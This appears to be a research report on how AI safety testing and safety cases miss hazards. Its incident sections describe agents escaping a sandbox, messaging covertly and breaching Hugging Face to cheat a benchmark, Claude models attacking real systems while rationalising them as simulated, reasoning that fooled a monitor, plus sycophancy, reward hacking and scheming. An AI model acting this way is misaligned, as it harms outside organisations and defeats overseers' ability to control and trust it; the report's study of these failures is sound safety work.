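All three columns rank the models in the same order. This could reflect a general quality of safety, but the comparisons are not fully independent. OpenAI released Astra and Sol on the same day, and the two probably share much of their training, so the ranking is closer to a comparison of two developers than of three separate models. The chemical and biological tests also use the same kinds of attack.

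Models rank differently on other hazards. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest in a test of resistance to hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection). The seven best scores for reward hacking, however, all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. A buyer who chose a model by its reward-hacking score could therefore pass over some of the models that best resist hidden instructions.

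A result for one model is also an unreliable guide to others in the same family. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released six days before Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice Neon's rate. These estimates are imprecise, though. Claude Opus 5.5's reward-hacking score of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about how a model will behave when more is. Faisal cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This is a much weaker reason to trust a model that doesn't cheat than to worry about one that does, because a model can do its coding tasks honestly and still answer a question about nerve agents.

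Gray Swan's tracker lists 16 results for Astra but only 8 for Neon, and its four areas of catastrophic risk do not include nuclear or radiological weapons. A reader who infers the missing scores from the available ones is assuming that scores on some hazards predict scores on others, and the prompt-injection results call that assumption into question.

### The same model in a team

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning AI Teams* that safe behaviour may not carry over from a tested system to an untested one, even when both use the same model and should therefore share its general ability, training data and values. Using five of Anthropic's Claude models, they compared single agents with teams in which every agent ran on the same model.

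In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents gave up. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home cost $500 each, which brought the average to at least $1,445 per patient.

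Each team had one project manager and eight programmers who each wrote part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The second task, a program that recommends news articles, contradicts any expectation from these results that the most capable models are the most dangerous in teams. Its safety goal was to avoid recommending misinformation, and its business goal was to attract views. Mythos Preview had the smallest drop of the five models, at 3 points, while the others lost between 12 and 17. The difference between single agents and teams on one task would have been a poor guide to the difference on the other.

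Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program. They were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Controlling for these three behaviours shrank the advantage of single agents from 24 points to 4. The explanation fits the news task less well, because the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the difference there in only one of the five models.

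Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification. A developer would have to test the team to learn that it needed this remedy, because an agent tested alone has no other agent to leave the problem to.

The study doesn't show how often teams are less safe in general. Srinivasan and colleagues chose both programming tasks because earlier work had found a difference there, and in each task a safety goal conflicts with a business goal. They also tested only Claude models. But one clear failure is enough to disprove the assumption that a team of safe agents is safe.

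### Estimating how much remains unseen

All these inferences start from known hazards. A statistical method called the Good-Turing estimate addresses hazards that nobody has yet seen, and it needs no assumption about how one hazard relates to another. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type:

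$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of observations}}$$

Suppose a log contains 200 incidents involving an AI model, sorted into types. Most types appear several times, but 12 appear only once. Dividing 12 by 200 gives an estimated chance of about 6% that the next incident will be of a type that isn't in the log.

To see why this works, take one incident out of the log and ask whether it would have surprised somebody who had seen only the other 199. It would have done so only if it was the sole example of its type. Repeating this for every incident gives 12 surprises in 200. If future incidents come from the same source as past ones, the next should be a surprise about as often. (With a count as small as 12, the estimate is rough. Chance alone could easily move it by a couple of percentage points.)

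The method can suit incident logs because the same types of incident keep recurring in real use, and the estimate depends on how often they repeat. But the log has to be a fair sample. The estimate will be off if users report embarrassing failures and ignore dull ones, or if one criminal campaign produces 50 linked incidents. The estimate will also be out of date once the developer changes the model or people start using the model for something else. It also depends on how incidents are sorted. If a clerk splits "phishing" into a separate type for each language, more types will appear only once, and the same incidents will produce a higher estimate.

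The estimate doesn't work for lists drawn up by experts. An expert who lists 24 hazards writes each one down once, so the formula gives 24/24, a 100% chance that the next hazard is new, only because people don't repeat items in a list. Pooling several lists doesn't solve the problem. If five experts each name the same ten hazards, there are 50 mentions and none of the hazards is mentioned only once, so the estimate is 0%, even though the experts may have read the same papers and overlooked the same hazards. The large developers' frameworks overlap in a similar way, partly because the developers are subject to the same laws. A developer that relies on such a list has to argue that it is complete, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does under the claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient".

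Even with a perfect log, the 6% measures how often new types will turn up, but not how bad they will be. Suppose 60 of the next 1,000 incidents are of new types. If 59 of them cost $10,000 each and the other costs $1 billion, that one incident accounts for more than 99.9% of the damage from new types. The estimate would still be 6% if all 60 cost $10,000 each. A type that makes up one incident in a million adds almost nothing to the estimate, however many people it could kill.

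## Failures that fell outside the tests

In a few documented cases since 2025, a developer's checks found no problems, the model then misbehaved in a way the checks didn't cover, and the developer added a test for that behaviour. Missing tests explain some of these cases better than others, because in several, staff had seen a warning and proceeded anyway.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It agreed with users too readily, flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Staff could see the problem by Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

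OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a model update. Automated tests covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and experts talked to the model to judge how it felt to use. Safety tests mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also compared the new version with the old one in a trial with a small number of ordinary users. The automated tests generally looked good and the users liked the update, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on its models, but their work was not yet part of the process.

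The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy. People often like being agreed with, so a model can win a comparison because it is sycophantic. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI was therefore training and testing the model partly on users' approval, and a flaw that increases approval can get through both.

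OpenAI did not test the GPT-4o update for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The missing test only partly explains the release. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on that impression alone. It released the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

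After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It later added emotional reliance to its standard tests.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw. The AI agents got out of their sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They did this without being told to, while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

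Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

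According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. This fits the third kind of gap, a test in conditions unlike real use, because any attacks the validation included were weaker than the one the agents carried out.

There is less evidence about how OpenAI had tested the agents' behaviour. It built a test only after the breach to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. This is good evidence that OpenAI hadn't tested for this behaviour in these conditions, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had run no alignment tests on the research model. Wijk and colleagues can't settle the matter, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the causes in training and the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI now plans to run alignment tests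 throughout a model's development, including for models it uses only internally, which suggests that it had tested such models less thoroughly before.

OpenAI's 2025 policy listed the hazard, at least in broad terms, by tracking cyberattack and including long-range autonomy as a research category. But the policy tied regular measurement to releases, and most of the agents ran on a model with no release planned. By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

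Results on the new test also depended heavily on the conditions. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model did this in 20% of runs in the bare research setup and 0.2% in the ChatGPT setup. A tester who tried 300 independent runs in the ChatGPT setup would have a 55% chance of never seeing it happen. That result would be good evidence about ChatGPT but almost no evidence about the company's own research environment.

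Much of the failure had little to do with test coverage. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Staff had also missed chances to act on warning signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the staff on call judged it too minor to act on and advised that the run need not stop. A new test would not have helped there, because staff already had the warning. After an outage in early July the company fixed some of the weaknesses and restarted the evaluations on 7 July, a day before the agents reached the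 internet again.

### Anthropic's review of its own evaluations

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in records the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

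All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into a real system but stopped when it recognised what it had done. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon a task that had become impossible, but a fault in the test setup prevented it from doing so.

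In July Anthropic judged that these were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of the exercise. If that had been right, better tests of the models would have been largely irrelevant. But in September Anthropic changed its mind after a closer study. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in biased ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly.

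Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, but its testing before release did not show that they could be this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets, so the incidents mainly belong to the third kind of gap. Biased reasoning was also partly untested, because Anthropic had not been tracking it closely or measuring it across training runs.

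As with GPT-4o, there was a weak warning sign before release. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake. A test that measured the right behaviour might have shown a large enough difference to justify choosing the other version.

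Anthropic has since added three simulated scenarios to its standard pre-release testing. One is a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, one is a task that can't be finished without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, and one is a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The table shows the share of runs in which each of four models misbehaved.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
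|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out so clearly in the first column that the test would probably have raised concern if Anthropic had run it before release. However, Anthropic designed the test after the incidents, when it knew what to look for. The table could also create new false assurance. Mythos 5.1 has a clean result in the last two columns, and a reader who saw only those would not guess that it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs.

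These percentages are rough guides at best. The program that runs the scenarios tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates. A harder problem is that the models did serious harm in the hacking exercise only when they had said, correctly, that the situation was in some way fake. The condition that mattered in the real incidents was an open internet connection that the model had been told did not exist. Anthropic can't recreate that faithfully without putting outsiders at risk again.

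Anthropic's monitoring of evaluations was also incomplete. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a company-wide effort to strengthen security that began in April had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records afterwards. Reviewing all of them might not have been enough. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning described everything as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

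Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar incident from 25 to 28 July. In 10 of its 122 runs of hacking challenges, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The attempts failed and did no known harm, according to the institute's paper, which Willison (2026) quotes. Pinsent Masons reports that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do there. That decision about how to run a test doesn't establish that anybody had failed to list or test the hazard, so the incident should not count as a coverage failure on this evidence.

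### Whether anyone could have listed the hazards

OpenAI did not need foresight to test for sycophancy, because it had already documented the behavior. The 2026 incidents are harder to judge because people had predicted parts of them but not the whole.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* argues that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already led people to expect that frontier models could carry out an attack like this, though the exact details would have been hard to predict. But people could expect this capability without expecting models to use it, unprompted, to cheat on a benchmark. One of the three independent investigators wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

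One of the main causes was visible in OpenAI's results before the incident. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Anyone who had asked what a very persistent agent does with an impossible task could have listed the hazard in general terms. OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to ask, because both had seen models cheat on tasks in training.

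A general entry such as "agents may break rules when stuck" is much less specific than a test that would have caught these cases. At least four conditions differed between exercises: whether the model was told it had no internet access, whether that was true, whether the task could be solved, and whether the instructions said which systems were off limits. These make 16 combinations, and testing each one 150 times would take 2,400 runs. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so the whole set would take roughly 24,000 to 82,000 hours of agents' work. A large developer could run that in parallel, but ten such conditions would make 1,024 combinations, and testers would have to guess which ones mattered.

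Some remedies don't depend on guessing the right combination. Anthropic now asks its outside partners to confirm that each challenge can be solved, check that the sandbox is sealed, tell the model what it must not touch, and monitor every run live. These steps would have helped against several versions of the problem, including ones nobody had imagined.

### Why the cases give no rate

One case is enough to show that good results on a developer's usual tests do not rule out serious problems elsewhere. Estimating how often gaps in testing lead to such problems requires different evidence, because these cases became known only after something failed.

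Since no developer tests for every hazard, an investigator who looks for a gap in testing after a failure will always find one. Suppose developers make 200 releases, all with some hazard untested, and 4 of them end in a publicly known failure (invented numbers). The 4 failed releases had gaps in testing, but so did the 196 with no known failure. It is more useful to establish whether a test for the missing hazard would have detected the problem, as Anthropic's new hacking exercise probably would have for Mythos 5.

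Dividing incidents by test runs doesn't solve this. Anthropic's first three incidents occurred in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, and the institute's in 10 of 122, or about 1 in 12. The second rate is roughly 1,900 times the first, largely because Anthropic searched a huge, varied collection of runs while the institute counted attempts at challenges where it had already found trouble. Neither rate measures how often a model with clean results turns out to be dangerous. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but there is no total to divide that count by.

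The list of known cases is also incomplete. Anthropic managed to reach two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The company found the incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and the earliest had gone undetected for about seven months.

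## How safety cases handle hazards nobody has listed or tested

To rule out surprises like these before a release, a developer has to use what it learned from the hazards it tested to argue about those it didn't test. Such an argument usually goes in a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and engineers now also write them for cars, hospitals and high-rise buildings.

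*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", the argument breaks that down into smaller claims, the evidence supports those claims, and the scope sets out the conditions under which they hold. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. An untested hazard should therefore count against release, but it can do so only if the argument includes it.

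### Where the list has to be complete

Typically, the top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and the developer supports it with one claim for each hazard it has identified. A small hypothetical case might look like this:

- Top claim: the model is acceptably safe to release.
  - Claim 1: the model gives no significant help with biological weapons. (Evidence: virology tests.)
  - Claim 2: the model gives no significant help with cyberattacks. (Evidence: hacking exercises.)
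  - Claim 3: the model can't escape its developer's control. (Evidence: tests of autonomy.)
  - Completeness claim: no other hazard matters, and the risks that remain are acceptable when added together.

The first three claims are about the model, while the completeness claim is about the list. The top claim needs all four:

$$C_1 \wedge C_2 \wedge C_3 \wedge C_{\text{complete}} \Rightarrow \text{acceptably safe}$$

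Suppose the model can help somebody make a nerve agent, and nobody thought to list chemical weapons. Claims 1 to 3 are still true, and a reviewer who repeats every test will find nothing wrong with them. But the completeness claim is false, so the other three don't support the conclusion. The model might still be acceptably safe, since making a nerve agent also takes ingredients and a laboratory, but the developer has given no reason to believe that it is.

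The second half of the completeness claim can fail even if every hazard is listed, because risks that are each below a threshold can exceed it when combined.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to conclusion. A broken virology test would be a defeater for claim 1. A missing hazard is a defeater for the step from the hazard claims to the top claim, so checking the evidence for each listed hazard more carefully doesn't reveal it.

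### Two early designs for frontier AI

Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a general-purpose model that anybody with a free account could use. It rests on an inability argument, meaning that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm even if it or its user tries. The argument has one claim for each capability "red line" that the model must not have crossed. The evidence for the list of red lines is a "risk identification report", which covers how the developer looked for and sorted risks and who outside the company checked the work.

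The safety case depends heavily on that one report. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their sketch would be sufficient, and they write that assessing every risk scenario individually is virtually impossible for a system with such open-ended uses. They suggest, among other things, writing cases for specific applications instead of general release. This shortens the list of hazards, because a model that only summarises X-ray reports inside one hospital has far fewer ways to do harm. But it also gives up most of what people want a general-purpose model for, and the developer then has to prevent other uses.

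Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in much more detail. Their template makes a separate completeness or adequacy claim at nearly every step:

| What has to be complete or adequate | Support in the template |
|---|---|
| The list of risk domains, of which cyber is one | Outside assessments and standard hazard analyses, but beyond the template's scope |
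| The division of cyberattacks into conventional and novel | True by definition |
| The choice of attackers, methods and targets to consider | Published risk modelling and outside validation |
| The aspects of the test tasks that need checking | Assumed |
| The ways of running the tests | Expert input |
| The reasons a test might understate the model's ability | Assumed |

The division into conventional and novel attacks covers every possible attack, but it puts everything unforeseen into the "novel" branch, where the developer has to support the claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues support it with monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case and a plan for taking the model offline. That evidence could show that the developer would notice a new kind of attack and respond, but not that there is no risk of one. Goemans and colleagues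 list two defeaters themselves: harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

The best protection safety cases offer against an unlisted attack is to test the easiest attacks. If a model can't help a beginner with those, it probably can't help with harder, unlisted ones. This reasoning from prerequisites fails if the unlisted attack is easier than the listed ones.

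Goemans and colleagues admit that frontier AI is so opaque and open-ended that it is hard to claim any safety analysis is complete. They call dealing with this uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier safety cases.

The challenge has grown since 2024, as Buhl and colleagues expected. Inability arguments no longer work for some of the main hazards, because Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help with known weapons and OpenAI's Astra has reached the Critical level for cyber. A developer must instead argue that safeguards prevent the harm (a control argument) or that the model reliably behaves well (a trustworthiness argument). Control arguments in particular provide little assurance about unlisted hazards, because many safeguards target only one domain.

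### One requirement for every pathway

A developer could avoid listing every pathway to harm by showing that they all require the same thing. Google DeepMind tried this in 2025 for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't want. It argued that a scheming model used inside the company could cause severe harm only if it was aware of its own situation and as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and it used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both abilities.

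*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument. They looked for cases of severe harm without stealth and offered two. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

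CrowdStrike is the better counter-example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used as a threshold for severe harm. Google DeepMind could reply that both were accidents and that its case was only about scheming, but a scheming model with access to a critical system might also need to get only one bad change through ordinary checks. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether harm from mistakes was in scope. They noted that the company's safety framework tested for misuse, misalignment and automated AI research, but not for combinations of these, for mistakes or for harm from several systems interacting. This suggests that a theory about all pathways needs at least as much evidence as a list of them, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

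### A checklist of doubts

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used the cyber template to draw up a checklist of defeaters for developers to consider. One entry, "Unknown Unknowns", covers whether the developer has acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable. The suggested response is to state the limits of the evidence and draw up a monitoring plan. Three more entries, under "Completeness Uncertainty", cover dependence on other systems, unforeseen side effects, and conflicting assumptions between separate safety cases.

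A developer could satisfy the first entry without finding any new hazards. The other three are more useful, but they mostly concern how known things interact. The entry most likely to add hazards to the list appears under cognitive biases. It is a warning against considering only the risks that come to mind first, and its example is a developer that includes at least one threat absent from the literature.

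Barrett and colleagues don't expect developers to find all the defeaters themselves, because people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. They compare the writer to a defence lawyer who needs a prosecutor, and recommend challengers from inside and outside the company. In one of their examples, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident. One of those involved said it helped that the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

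They also calculated how confident a developer would have to be in each part of a case. For a fragment with seven independent parts, all of which must hold, 95% confidence in the whole requires

$$0.95^{1/7} \approx 99.3\%$$

in each part. Suppose that six parts reach that level, but the developer is only 80% sure that its list of hazards is complete. Confidence in the whole then falls to about 77%. Even if the other six parts were certain, it couldn't exceed 80%, so a developer in this position would gain far more from another search for hazards than from better tests of the ones it has.

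The 80% would be a guess. Barrett and colleagues tried to make such guesses more repeatable by asking 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Seven of the answers fell between 62% and 73%. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model can easily make the same mistake. Nobody can use this method to score a defeater that isn't on the list.

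### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), made the aircraft's safety case the classic example of false assurance.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, took four years to write the case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base took part, and that very few of them knew the case existed. The handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. He says that safety cases of this kind had "lulled people into a sense of false security".

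When BAE Systems handed over the Nimrod safety case, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the extract from the inquiry's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups may overlap, but at least 40% of the hazards still needed work. In the same extract, the inquiry blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

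Missing hazards only partly explain the failure of the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave says that the case missed obvious risks and didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment where the fire started. But he also says that the fatal risk was among the 40% of listed hazards that nobody had properly closed off. A longer list would not have helped much with that risk, because what was needed was for somebody to read the existing list and refuse to sign off.

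Haddon-Cave also warns about a wording pointed out by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York: "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated." Because of the word "identified", the sentence doesn't claim that every hazard was found, and a hurried reader may not notice. Haddon-Cave recommends arguing that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and showing where more work is needed. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" for the same reason, but he calls them invaluable when properly used.

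Regulators still teach the lesson. The MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on military air safety cases, uses Nimrod to illustrate common pitfalls, and the nuclear regulator, ONR, includes an appendix on Nimrod in its guidance to inspectors.

### The dispute between safety engineers and AI safety researchers

Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety researchers have borrowed the safety case without most of the method behind it. They compare a frontier model to an aircraft engine, which is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its design that reduced the chance of harm. Testing before release is only one step among many. They argue that frontier AI developers mostly base their safety cases on having tested the model at release and found nothing bad.

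In conventional safety engineering, engineers start by identifying and listing hazards. They remove the ones they can and make the others less likely or less severe. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This work continues until the system is retired, and the safety case explains and justifies it. When the safety case becomes a formality, engineers call the result "paper safety".

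A developer that starts from its test results tends to list the hazards it has tests for, so the biases that shaped its choice of tests also shape the list. Starting from the system lets it list a hazard before anyone knows how to test for it. The timing of a safety case also affects what it leaves out. A case written for a release decision would not have covered the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

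The criticism is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who describe a safety case as a document that the developer starts during design and updates after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but say the paper discusses it only briefly. AI researchers also have a reason to rely on tests. An engine's designer knows what each part is for, but AI developers don't build a model's abilities one at a time and often discover them by testing. This is a good reason to give tests more weight than they have in aviation, but not to wait until release to ask what could go wrong.

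The engineers' method does not solve the completeness problem by itself either. Feakins and colleagues give an example in which the top claim, that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, rests on just two hazardous events: deceptive alignment and CBRN capabilities. The example is only an illustration, and they say it is unclear which events belong on such a list. Still, it omits cyberattack, and a reader who accepted both branches would have no grounds for accepting the top claim.

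### Hazard logs and structured searches

Safety engineers build and maintain lists of hazards with tools such as the hazard log, a running record of the hazards people have identified and what they decided to do about each. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* tells British military projects to keep the log for the system's whole life and to update it after an incident, a design change or the discovery of a new hazard. It also says the log should show later readers "what decisions were taken, when and why".

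AI developers could use the same tool to keep track of weak warnings. Before the Hugging Face breach, an open entry for agents getting round their isolation would have recorded the message-board sighting and the later security alert together, though whoever was in charge might still have restarted the evaluations. Reviewers could also use the log to distinguish hazards the developer considered and set aside from those nobody had thought of, which they can't do from a list of test results.

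But a log contains only what people put in it, so engineers also search for hazards systematically. Goemans and colleagues mention two methods. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers ask how each component could fail and what would happen next. In system-theoretic process analysis, they examine the controls on a system and ask when giving a command, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time would be dangerous.

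A third method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), uses a fixed set of guidewords. Engineers apply each word to each step of a process. Take the step "the agent asks a person before deleting files":

- "No": the agent doesn't ask, perhaps because the instruction to ask dropped out when it summarised a long task.
- "More": the agent asks so often that people approve without reading.
- "Late": the agent asks after it has deleted the files.
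- "Other than": the agent asks another agent instead of a person.

The first of these is the memory failure that none of the six memory benchmarks tested. Applying 7 guidewords to each of 30 steps would give a team 210 questions to discuss, which is a few days' work.

HAZOP needs a description of the system to work through, so it suits some parts of frontier AI better than others. A developer can describe a sandbox, a permission system or a release procedure step by step, but nobody can do the same for everything people might do with a general-purpose model. HAZOP would therefore probably find more of the hazards in how a company runs its agents than in what strangers might ask a chatbot.

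An outside team can search too, and its list gives a rough check on the developer's. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case recommend doing this and comparing the results. Suppose a developer lists 20 hazards, a separate team lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the developer's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are about 30 in total, and the two teams have missed 5 of them. But if the second team had read the developer's list first, 14 of its 15 might match, and the same calculation would suggest that almost nothing was missing. (The numbers are invented, and the method also assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find.)

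### Allowing for what the analysis leaves out

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident by tracing sequences of failures and adding up their probabilities. They distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in the total. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty is doubt about how to represent what happens, such as how a fire spreads. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the analysis has left out something important.

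In a safety case, engineers treat known and unknown omissions differently. For a known omission, such as earthquakes, they can estimate the most it could plausibly add to the risk, or show that it is too small to matter. They can't calculate the effect of omissions nobody knows about, so they rely on safety margins and on defence in depth, which means several independent barriers that don't depend on having predicted the cause of the accident.

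AI developers could copy the first part fairly easily by giving an upper estimate of the risk from each hazard they chose not to test. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers should also estimate the risk from unknown hazards. They examined five developers' frameworks, all now superseded or at least old, and found that none provided for estimating total risk. They point out that "We have addressed all the pathways we know of" is a weaker claim than having addressed all the important ones. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no unevaluated threat model carried substantial risk, but it left out highly persuasive models because it didn't understand them well enough.

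Any estimate of the risk from unknown hazards would be little more than a guess, but it can help show that a target is unrealistic. Buhl and colleagues give as a sample objective that the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths stays below 1 in 10 million. Suppose the listed hazards account for half of that probability, and an unlisted one, if it exists, would cause such an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. To meet the target, the developer would have to be 99.5% sure that no such hazard exists. It is hard to imagine any search for hazards justifying that much confidence.

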